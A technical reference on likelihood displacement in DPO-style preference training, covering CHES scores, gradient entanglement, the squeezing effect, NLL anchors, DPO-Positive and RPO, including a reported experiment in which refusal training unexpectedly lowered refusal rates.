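Two other measures of similarity did much worse and failed to isolate the harmful pairs. One was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, which the DPO-Positive paper had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by either measure, the chosen responses gained likelihood in almost every group, and the few losses were small.

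The experiment used the version of CHES without length normalization, and length may explain part of its success. In the highest-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer, as in a hair-braiding tutorial where the chosen response has 268 tokens and the rejected one has 564. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is usually longer. In one of these, the chosen response is a 508-token crab bisque recipe and the rejected one is a 16-token non-answer. Razin and colleagues did not include a baseline that used only length, so it is unclear how much the embeddings add beyond length.

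### When refusal training reduces refusals

The most worrying example of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and kept 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

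Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, which makes those pairs similar to "No" and "Never". In one of Llama's pairs, for a request to promote a pyramid scheme, the two refusals differed by a few words.

One epoch of DPO (about a dozen updates at this size) reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. After training, Llama wrote the pyramid-scheme email. Safety training usually makes models refuse more and help somewhat less, but these models became less safe even though refusal was the only goal.

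Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a likelihood anchor on the chosen responses. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the weight that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts (0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma). The second remedy kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The third replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the log-likelihood of the chosen responses.

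| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO + NLL | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the anchor |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

As intended, the anchor made the chosen refusals more likely, and the models did not become less safe. Filtering raised the refusal rate further, even though it made the chosen refusals much less likely. Their probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. The likelihood of the chosen text is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the refusal rate. The anchor's success is also weak evidence about off-target behaviour, because its text directly demonstrated refusing such prompts.

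The comparison has some weaknesses. Keeping 5% of about 370 pairs leaves fewer than 20, so the filtered runs had much less training than the others. Filtering also worked only when it was drastic. Refusals still rose when Razin and colleagues kept 15% of the pairs, but fell again when they kept more. The gold runs used a fifth of the learning rate of the other runs, which by itself would limit the damage.

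In the experiment, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, and training on only the two-refusal pairs or only the two-non-refusal pairs also reduced refusals. When responses fall into obvious categories, checking whether both responses in a pair belong to the same one may find many of the harmful pairs without any embeddings.

This does not mean that DPO generally makes models less safe. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used it successfully for general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable and displacement is often benign. They did not test whether CHES filtering helps for instruction following.

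### Gradient entanglement

A second account needs no assumptions about embeddings. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, start from the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. Let g+ be the gradient of log π(y+|x), the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g− the gradient of log π(y−|x). A DPO update moves the parameters by C × (g+ − g−), where C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the margin. For a small step,

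change in log π(y+|x) ≈ C × (‖g+‖² − g+ · g−)

change in log π(y−|x) ≈ C × (g+ · g− − ‖g−‖²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of a vector. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes less likely when g+ · g− is greater than ‖g+‖². Put differently, the cosine of the angle between the gradients must exceed ‖g+‖/‖g−‖, so a chosen response is most at risk when the gradients are similar and the rejected one is longer.

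If g+ has length 2, g− has length 3 and the cosine is 0.8, their inner product is 4.8. The chosen log-likelihood changes by −0.8C and the rejected one by −4.2C, so both fall and the margin grows by 3.4C. With the lengths swapped, the chosen log-likelihood rises by 4.2C and the rejected one by 0.8C. This second outcome is a problem in safety training, where the aim may be to make the rejected response rarer, though it isn't displacement. The chosen log-likelihood cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because a small enough DPO step never reduces the margin.

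Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer than the chosen one. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall. The chosen summaries became more likely under four losses that explicitly reward the chosen response's likelihood, including RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO-Positive, as expected from a term that gives g+ more weight.

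The CHES score is closely related to this condition. If one considers only the unembedding gradients and sets the coefficients in Razin and colleagues' formula to one, g+ · g− becomes S+ · S− and ‖g+‖² becomes S+ · S+. A positive CHES score is thus a rough sign that the chosen response will lose likelihood, and computing it takes a forward pass instead of two gradients per pair.

Yuan and colleagues also examined which tokens make the gradients similar. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed in a single word, "positive" or "negative". When that word was the whole response, the chosen label became more likely. When the same words followed it in both responses, the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while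 those of the shared words were very similar, with some cosine similarities close to one.

Their theory of the shared ending's role assumes that the model assigns its words higher probability after the chosen label than after the rejected one. A DPO step then leaves the words before the label unchanged, makes the chosen label more likely and makes the words after it less likely. If the ending is long enough, the chosen response becomes less likely overall.

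However, the condition did not predict these results. In the runs with shared endings, the chosen response should have gained likelihood according to the measured gradients, but it lost some. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose. Entanglement explains well why the two likelihoods tend to move together, but this experiment gives little reason to trust the condition's exact threshold.

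Pairs that differ in one word caused displacement in the tweet experiment, but edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. The two groups' findings seem to conflict, probably because ordinary preference pairs differ in most of their words. Among such pairs, the number of edits is a weak indicator of how similarly the model represents the two responses.

The formulas of Yuan and colleagues cover only the chosen and rejected responses, so they do not predict where lost probability goes. The same calculation shows that the log-likelihood of any third response z changes by about C × (g_z · g+ − g_z · g−). It rises if z's gradient has a larger dot product with the chosen response's gradient than with the rejected one's. Razin and colleagues use this to identify which single tokens gain probability, but they found no simple description of which longer responses do. A developer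 can still compute the change for a few responses of particular concern, such as compliance with a harmful request.

Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting. Both conditions then always hold for small steps, since a cosine cannot exceed one. They also propose contrasting only the tokens that distinguish the two responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses sampled from the model, by defining a score for each token's influence that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

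### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the push against the rejected response, which can cause what they call the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's probability through a softmax raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and it can take probability from every other token as well as from the rejected one.

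Suppose a model picks one of four tokens, A to D, where B is the chosen response and D is the rejected one. The table shows the effect of one large step (size 2) applied directly to the scores.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing B up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| B (chosen) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

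With only the downward push, A gains 0.19, about four times as much as D loses, and the chosen token B becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses this effect to explain why even desired outputs become less likely when DPO runs for too long on off-policy responses (those the model did not write itself).

The last column shows a problem with this explanation. DPO also pushes B up, and in this setting the pushes cancel for every token except B and D. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response can never lose probability if the responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model that trains only its last layer and starts with several equally likely tokens. The drops in probability in the one-word experiments must therefore have come from changes in the hidden embedding, which the squeezing explanation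 leaves out.

The proof does not cover longer responses, where squeezing may still matter. Once two responses have diverged, the upward push acts on what follows the chosen words and the downward push acts on what follows the rejected words, so the two pushes no longer cancel within a single softmax.

The accounts also differ on where the probability goes. Squeezing moves it to whatever the model already considers most likely, while the embedding theory says it moves to tokens that align with the difference between the chosen and rejected ones, which may start out unlikely. The refusal experiment seems to fit the embedding theory better. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so squeezing would probably have moved probability to other refusals, but it went to compliance. This evidence is only suggestive, because squeezing acts on individual tokens, and a likely token can begin an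 unlikely response.

Later work mostly tries to control the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but according to this analysis the reduction is often too small, and the rejected response's part of the gradient stays large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* argues that the same push amplifies errors in directions where the loss curves steeply. Its remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for solutions where small changes do not raise the loss much. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but the proof by Razin and colleagues contradicts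 this, at least for single tokens.

However, weakening the downward push may make the model generalize less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's update into a part that raises chosen responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. On data like the training data, raising chosen responses accounted for most of the model's progress, and lowering rejected ones had no clear effect on where the model ended up. On data unlike the training data, lowering rejected responses did affect the outcome, later in training. The paper suggests that this may be one reason why DPO generalizes better than SFT. If so, the push against rejected responses is also a likely source of changes in off-target behaviour, and an anchor on the chosen responses does not remove that push.

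### Pairs that affect each other

The CHES score measures each pair separately, but a model trains on thousands of them. Razin and colleagues work out how a second pair affects the chosen response of the first when all responses are single tokens. If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, the second pair can make the first one's chosen token less likely in two cases. The more obvious one is a contradiction, where one prompt's chosen token is the other's rejected token.

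In the other case, the two pairs have similar prompts but nothing else in common. Suppose one pair prefers "Yes" over "No", and the other prefers "Sure" over "Never". If the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Never" on the first prompt, training on the second pair makes "Yes" less likely on that prompt. This may be common, because Razin and colleagues found a positive inner product between the hidden embeddings of every two prompts in the part of the dataset they checked.

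*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports something similar for full responses. After training on a single pair, responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. With many pairs, the gradient from one pair affected related responses in others. The paper calls this semantic spillover and considers it a possible cause of displacement. A dataset whose pairs all have low CHES scores could therefore still cause some displacement, so a developer who filters by CHES should also track the chosen likelihoods during training.

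Filtering also discards any useful information in the similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs can be informative even when they are unsuitable for a margin-maximizing loss. It proposes treating them as noisy comparisons that indicate the direction of an underlying objective, instead of training on them directly with a DPO-style loss.

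## How the anchor changes each update

A DPO update on one preference pair moves the parameters by η × w × (g+ − g−), where η is the learning rate and w, the strength β × σ(−β × m) of the push, starts at 0.050 for β = 0.1. An anchor on the chosen response adds η × λ × g+ to this movement. For a small step, each log-likelihood changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the movement:

change in log π(y+|x) ≈ η × [(w + λ) × ‖g+‖² − w × g+ · g−]

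change in log π(y−|x) ≈ η × [(w + λ) × g+ · g− − w × ‖g−‖²]

In these formulas, λ multiplies −log π(y+|x), summed over tokens. If a recipe averages the NLL over tokens instead, the effective λ is the recipe's λ divided by the response length, so a λ of 1 on a 50-token response acts like 0.02.

Razin and colleagues prove that the first formula is exact for training on one pair with infinitely small steps. The anchor's own contribution, λ × ‖g+‖², is never negative, so it never lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The anchor's effect on any other response, including the rejected one, depends on an inner product that can be positive or negative.

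### When the chosen response stops falling

Setting the first formula to zero shows how strong the anchor has to be. The chosen response stops losing likelihood when

λ > w × (g+ · g− / ‖g+‖² − 1)

If the right-hand side is negative, DPO raises the chosen response's probability without the anchor. Otherwise, the required λ is proportional to w and grows with the inner product of the two gradients. It cannot exceed w × (‖g−‖/‖g+‖ − 1), because an inner product is at most the product of the vectors' lengths.

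In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, g+ had length 2, g− had length 3 and their inner product was 4.8. DPO alone lowered the probability of both responses. The table shows what happens to this pair as λ increases.

| Effect of the anchor | λ must exceed | At w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen response stops falling | 0.2 × w | 0.010 |
| The rejected response starts rising | 0.875 × w | 0.044 |
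| The margin starts shrinking | 4.25 × w | 0.21 |

As the last row shows, the anchor reduces the margin on this pair, even though it is meant to support the chosen response. Per unit of learning rate, it raises the chosen log-likelihood by 4λ and the rejected one by 4.8λ. This happens whenever g+ · g− is greater than ‖g+‖², which is also the condition for DPO to lower the chosen log-likelihood, so the anchor reduces the margin on exactly the pairs that need it. At λ = 1, the first update would raise the rejected log-likelihood by 4.59 and the chosen one by only 3.96 per unit of learning rate, making the model worse at telling the two responses apart.

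Yuan and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a general family of preference losses. A supervised term loosens the condition for the chosen response to become more likely and tightens the condition for the rejected response to become less likely. Both conditions are guaranteed to hold when (w + λ)/w equals ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, which in the example means λ = 0.5 × w. No constant λ can satisfy this equation for long, because w changes during training and the gradient lengths differ from pair to pair.

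The thresholds also explain why a weight that works with one preference loss can be useless with another. When Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with IPO, anchor weights below 10 had no noticeable effect, so they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 and selected 1,000 for both models. At their settings, IPO penalizes the squared distance from a margin of 50, so its initial w is 100, or 2,000 times DPO's. The weight of 1,000 is therefore 10 times w, while the weights they had selected for DPO were 2 and 20 times w. With this anchor, the log-likelihood of the chosen refusals rose by 10 on Gemma and 20 on Llama, whereas under IPO alone it fell by 73 and 66.

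### Why the anchor gains relative force

Because w shrinks as the margin grows while λ stays constant, a λ that is small relative to w at the start can pass one threshold after another. Suppose λ = 0.02 in the example and, unrealistically, the gradients stay fixed. At the start, λ is 0.4 × w, and each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Once the margin reaches about 12, the rejected response also starts to become more likely. At a margin of about 30, the two terms' effects on the margin cancel, so it stops growing, but both responses continue to gain likelihood.

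With SLiC the change is abrupt. Its ranking loss has a constant gradient until the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and zero gradient after that. The anchor is then the only term acting on the pair, so training on that pair is ordinary SFT.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, treat the anchor's persistence as its main benefit. They take the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, π+ and π−:

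∂L/∂π+ = −w/π+ and ∂L/∂π− = w/π−

As the rejected probability π− goes to zero, w shrinks in proportion to (π−)^β. The first derivative then vanishes, while the second grows without limit for any β below one. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually loses the ability to steer the chosen response and ends up only suppressing the rejected one. With an anchor, the first derivative becomes −(w + λ)/π+, which approaches −λ/π+ instead of zero, so training can still improve the chosen response. (The paper prints the supervised term in the loss with the wrong sign, but the derivatives are those of the correct version.)

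The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. An optimizer changes parameters rather than probabilities, and the gradient of π− with respect to the parameters is π− × g−. The tiny factor π− cancels the huge factor 1/π− in w/π−, leaving w × g−. The same calculation for the chosen response gives w × g+. Both pushes therefore fade together, and neither dominates. An appendix to *3D-Properties* similarly finds that the gradients on the scores of individual tokens are of the same scale for both responses.

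At common values of β, w also fades slowly. If the chosen likelihood stays constant and the rejected response becomes ten billion times less likely, the margin reaches 23 and w falls from 0.050 to 0.009. Over the same change, the derivative with respect to π− grows almost two-billion-fold, so it is a poor measure of the size of an update.

To illustrate their account, Yan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses appeared in the data as chosen, four appeared only as rejected, and two did not appear. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it as the two unseen responses gained. The experiment reproduces displacement in a network that shares parameters across responses, but it does not establish that vanishing derivatives are the cause, because overlapping gradients would produce the same curves.

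Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from either the larger of the two models or the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones from either the same Baichuan2 model or a Qwen model. Of the four combinations, only the one in which Baichuan2 had written both responses lowered the average log-likelihood per token of the chosen responses. It also gave the best results. With it, the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers that received full marks from GPT-4 rose from 32.2% to 37.1%. The share fell to 26.8% when the chosen responses came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Qwen. Keeping the chosen responses likely clearly did not separate the good runs from the bad ones here. They recommend the anchor based on the derivatives and their small network, and report no language-model results for it.

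### What happens to other responses

To preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, a developer has to look at responses outside the pair, including answers to other prompts. The anchor adds one term to the earlier formula for the log-likelihood of such a response z:

change in log π(z) ≈ η × [w × (g_z · g+ − g_z · g−) + λ × g_z · g+]

The new term raises the likelihood of z if z's gradient points in a similar direction to the chosen text's gradient, lowers it if the gradients point in opposing directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular.

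The table gives an example with two parameters, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have the same lengths and inner product as before. All changes are per unit of learning rate.

| Response | Gradient | Change from DPO | Change from the anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (2, 0) | −0.04 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| Rejected | (2.4, 1.8) | −0.21 | +0.48 | +0.27 |
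| z, aligned with the chosen text | (1, 1) | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| z, unrelated to it | (0, 1) | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| z, opposed to it | (−1, 1) | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

DPO lowers all three versions of z. Adding the anchor keeps the aligned version from falling, has no effect on the unrelated version's fall, and makes the opposed version fall almost four times as fast. The logged likelihood of the chosen response would look equally good in all three cases.

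Whether an aligned gradient preserves prior behaviour also depends on which way DPO is moving z. If z is a good answer that DPO makes less likely, an aligned gradient helps. But if z is something the model rarely did before, such as complying with a harmful request, and DPO is making it more likely, an aligned gradient adds to the drift, and only an opposed one would counteract it.

It is hard to know in advance which case applies to a real model. In the simplified model of Razin and colleagues, where the hidden embeddings are free parameters, most of g_z · g+ is a sum over pairs of positions, one in z and one in the chosen response. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the next tokens. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at both positions, and the chosen response continues with the first.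 The coefficient is then +0.42 if z continues with the same token and −0.48 if it continues with the second.

Since inner products between hidden embeddings are almost always positive, the anchor tends to support z where z uses the same words as the chosen response in a similar context, and to suppress z where it uses a competing word. A response that opens with the same words as the chosen one gets extra support. An anchor is thus likely to protect close variants of its own text, but for other responses the positive and negative terms mix.

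*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* comes close to measuring the sum instead of predicting it. The study splits each DPO update into its two halves and computes the inner product of each half with the gradient of a set of other responses, which the fully trained model had written to held-out prompts. Because gradients add, this separates two effects that a plot of likelihoods would mix. Across checkpoints, the estimates for the full update correlated almost perfectly with the actual change after one step. This supports using the small-step formulas to compare updates, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee the correct sign when the change is close to zero.

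When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on prompts from a different dataset, the half that raises chosen responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training and away from them later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar transition. An anchor on the chosen responses uses the same gradients, though it weights the pairs differently, so its effect on off-target text may well change sign during a run too. These measurements track movement towards the final model's answers and don't show whether the original model's answers are kept. To check directly whether the anchor is protecting the starting model's answers to off-target prompts, a developer could run the same calculation on those answers.

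The same study also found that shifting weight from the chosen half of the DPO loss to the rejected half during training gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval than ordinary DPO. A constant anchor does roughly the reverse, because the chosen text's share of the update grows as w shrinks. This result is a reason to doubt that emphasizing the chosen text more late in training is harmless, although win rates measure answer quality rather than preservation.

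### A model with three responses and one parameter

We can follow the anchor from the first update to the last in a small example. As in the earlier three-response example, a, b and c start with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the judge prefers a to b. But this model has only one parameter, h, which all the responses share. Each unit increase in h raises the score of a by 1 and the score of b by 2, and lowers the score of c by 1. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and β is again 0.1.

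The gradient of each response's log-likelihood is that response's multiplier minus the average multiplier under the current policy. At the start, that average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 − 0.10 × 1 = 1.25, so the gradients are −0.25 for a, 0.75 for b and −2.25 for c.

DPO trains only on a and b. Since g+ − g− is always −1, every step lowers h. This widens the margin, because b's score falls twice as fast as a's. It also raises the score of c, about which the judge expressed no preference. Nothing in the loss stops this, and c eventually gets all the probability.

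With an anchor, training settles where the two pushes cancel. The table shows where each loss leads.

| Training | Change in h | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| DPO, on the way to c = 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| DPO + NLL on a, λ = 0.1 | −0.66 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| DPO + NLL on a, λ = 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| NLL on a alone | −0.27 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

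At λ = 0.5, the anchor produces the desired result on the pair. The chosen response ends slightly above its starting probability, and the rejected response ends well below its own. The anchor also prevents the collapse onto c, but c still ends with more than twice its original probability. This increase is not visible in the margin or the likelihood of a.

Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because no anchor on a can make c settle below 0.18. Even the NLL term alone takes c to 0.18, since the best way to increase a's probability is to reduce h slightly. This takes probability from b, a's main competitor, and raises c as a side effect.

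The anchor's effect on c also changes direction during training. At the start, the gradients of a and c are both negative, so their inner product is positive and the anchor raises c. At λ = 0.5, it contributes 0.125 to the first reduction in h and DPO only 0.05, so most of the early drift comes from the anchor. The probability of a peaks when h has fallen by 0.27, and by then c has already grown by more than three quarters. After that, a's gradient is positive, and the anchor starts to raise h and lower c.

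The example exaggerates the problem because, with a single parameter, the probability of every response changes whenever one does. In a network with billions of parameters, the gradients of unrelated responses can be nearly perpendicular, and the anchor then has little effect on them. But the example still rules out a general guarantee, because an anchor can keep the probability of its own text fixed indefinitely while the probability of a response outside that text doubles.

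### Anchors that keep their relative strength

Some losses give the chosen response extra weight inside the preference loss instead of adding a separate term. Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which multiplies the chosen log-ratio by β+ and the rejected one by a smaller β−. Razin and colleagues also analyse this type of loss. Its update is the same as that of an ordinary preference loss plus an anchor, except that the anchor's weight λ shrinks in proportion to w, with λ/w fixed at β+/β− − 1.

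With β+ = 0.1 and β− = 0.08, the ratio is 0.25. In the example with gradients of length 2 and 3, this is just enough to stop the chosen response's likelihood from falling, while the rejected response's likelihood would keep falling throughout. The anchor never dominates the update, but it shrinks when the preference loss does.

In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a model trained with Flex-DPO at these settings gave fully correct answers to 30.1% of 2,000 MATH problems, compared with 29.9% for DPO. On a second mathematics test, the figures were 81.2% and 80.2%. These differences are too small to mean much. In poem generation, where the model has to follow strict rules of form, performance improved as β− was lowered to about 0.08, then declined as it was lowered further. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very small β− makes the method behave like SFT. This fits the formula, since at β− =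 0.01 the implied anchor is nine times as strong as the preference push.

Losses that divide each response's log-likelihood by its length, such as SimPO, change the balance in a similar way as a side effect. According to Yuan and colleagues, the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight is then the rejected length divided by the chosen length. For the hair-braiding pair described earlier, with 268 chosen and 564 rejected tokens, length normalization acts like an anchor of 1.1 × w. When the chosen response is longer, length normalization acts like a negative anchor.

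### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024) and designed it to act only when needed. They had noticed that DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen responses when the two responses in a pair differed in only a few tokens. This is common in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make a solution incorrect. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic on such problems, because so few responses are correct.

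The method subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × m − λ × d), where d = max(0, log π_ref(y+|x) − log π(y+|x))

The shortfall d measures how far the chosen response's log-likelihood has fallen below its reference value. If it hasn't fallen, d is zero and the loss is exactly the DPO loss.

The example pair from the start of this reference had a DPO loss of 0.313 for two very different outcomes. DPO-Positive gives the same loss when the chosen response gained likelihood, but at λ = 0.5 the loss is 1.70 when the chosen response's log-likelihood fell by 5. In the second case, the upward push on the chosen response is 0.49 and the downward push on the rejected one is 0.08, while DPO would apply 0.027 to each.

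The penalty also doesn't fade the way DPO's own push does. Because d is inside the sigmoid, a larger shortfall strengthens the whole update. While the penalty is active, it acts as an anchor with weight λ/β relative to the preference push, which is 5 in this case.

When DPO would lower the likelihood of a pair's chosen response, that likelihood falls until it reaches its reference value. The penalty then turns on, raises the likelihood, and turns off again. If the steps are small, the likelihood stays close to the reference value, and the penalty's average strength equals the minimum needed to keep it there. With the gradients of length 2 and 3, that strength is 0.2 × w, and the rejected response's likelihood keeps falling at 77% of its rate under plain DPO. An ordinary anchor achieves this balance only if λ happens to be set to the right value, and only until w changes.

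The limited experiments described earlier are consistent with this. In the summarization runs of Yuan and colleagues, chosen summaries became more likely on average under DPO-Positive. The penalty alone cannot raise a response's likelihood above its reference value, so the average probably increased because some responses rose as they would under DPO, while the penalty limited the decline of others. The penalty also stops once the chosen response is as likely as it was under the reference, which would explain why DPO-Positive stayed close to the reference in the long training runs by Cho and colleagues.

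None of these results cover behaviour outside the training task, which the penalty doesn't constrain directly. In the one-parameter model, the probability of the chosen response, a, first rises and then returns to its starting value of 0.45 when h has fallen by 0.52. Until then, DPO-Positive is identical to DPO, because the penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start, so it can't prevent earlier drift. From that point on, any λ above 0.34 holds the model in place, with probabilities of 0.45 for a, 0.27 for b and 0.28 for c. The probability of c has almost tripled, which is worse than under the ordinary anchor at λ = 0.5.

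## Choosing the text the anchor is computed on

A larger λ makes an anchor stronger, and a penalty like DPO-Positive's makes it more selective, but neither changes which text the anchor supports. A developer also has to choose that text, because an anchor slows the drift of another response only when the gradients of the anchor text and that response align suitably. Three common sources are the chosen responses in the preference pairs, responses the model wrote before preference training, and general data such as web pages or instruction-following examples.

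### What each source pulls the model towards

Let q be the distribution that the anchor text comes from. For a given prompt, the average NLL on this text splits into two parts:

average of −log π(y|x) over y from q = KL(q ‖ π) + H(q)

This follows from adding and subtracting log q(y|x) inside the average, which splits the NLL into two terms. The average of log q(y|x) − log π(y|x) is the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ π). The average of −log q(y|x) is the entropy H(q), which measures how varied the text is. H(q) does not depend on the policy, so minimizing the NLL means minimizing KL(q ‖ π).

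If the text is sampled from the reference model, then q = π_ref, and the average NLL equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus the entropy of π_ref, which is constant. In the two-response example from the first section, the reference gave each response a probability of 0.5 and the policy gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The average NLL is then 1.20, of which 0.51 is the divergence and 0.69 is the entropy.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so this average is already at its minimum. An anchor on the model's own samples therefore has no effect on average until the preference loss moves the policy, and then it pulls the policy back. An anchor on text from any other distribution starts pushing the policy away from its prior behaviour at the first update.

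An anchor on chosen responses pushes the model away from the reference by an amount that depends on where those responses came from. If both responses in each pair were sampled from the reference, a response appears among the chosen ones at most twice as often as the reference would produce it, because it must be one of the two samples. KL(q ‖ π_ref), where q is the distribution of chosen responses, therefore cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. This limit does not apply when people or a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, and the anchor may then train the model toward a new style while keeping the likelihoods of chosen responses up.

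The model's own samples have a different drawback, which is that on the prompts in the preference data they include the kind of response the judge rejected, so the anchor also limits the intended change. In the one-parameter example at λ = 0.5, anchoring on the reference's samples instead of a would hold c at 0.13 rather than 0.21, but b would fall only to 0.41 rather than 0.32. A developer can avoid this conflict by sampling responses to other prompts, but then has to find prompts that represent the behaviour worth keeping.

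The identity also holds only if samples are drawn with the reference's own probabilities. If a developer always takes the most likely token, or keeps only the samples that pass a quality filter, the anchor pulls the policy towards the resulting narrower distribution.

Even with proper samples, this direction of the KL divergence does little to prevent new behaviour. Suppose the reference gives a certain harmful answer once in a million responses, and the policy now gives it 5% of the time. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.05, whereas KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.49.

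A developer who has only text that the reference model didn't write can train the policy to match the reference's predictions on that text, rather than the text itself. The penalty at each position is the KL divergence between the reference's and the policy's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the reference gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7 and "couch" 0.3, and the text contains "couch". An NLL term raises the probability of "couch", but the KL penalty stays at zero until the policy's probabilities move away from the reference's, whoever wrote the text. The KL penalty requires an extra pass through the reference model for each anchor text.

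### A theory for anchoring on chosen responses

Liu and colleagues derive the anchor from a worst-case argument. To guard against a move towards responses that nobody compared, such as c in the three-response example, their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

maximize over π the minimum over r of: η × [average r under π − average r under π_base − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L_data(r)

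L_data(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the preference pairs, and η sets the weight of the worst case. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the objective measures the policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy, π_base.

This looks impractical, but it reduces to DPO with an SFT term in three steps.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The proof allows this if the set of candidate rewards is compact and satisfies a condition similar to convexity.

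2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is now the solution of the KL-penalized problem behind DPO, whose optimal value is β log Z(x). It remains to choose the reward that minimizes η × [β log Z(x) − average r under π_base] + L_data(r).

3. Write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). L_data becomes the DPO loss. Inside the brackets, the log Z terms cancel, leaving the average of −β log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses, plus a constant.

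The resulting loss is L_DPO + ηβ × NLL, with the NLL computed on responses from π_base, so λ = ηβ. The baseline policy determines the text the anchor is computed on. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline but also mention the initial model's responses. If the initial model's responses are used, the anchor becomes ηβ × KL(π_ref ‖ π), by the identity above.

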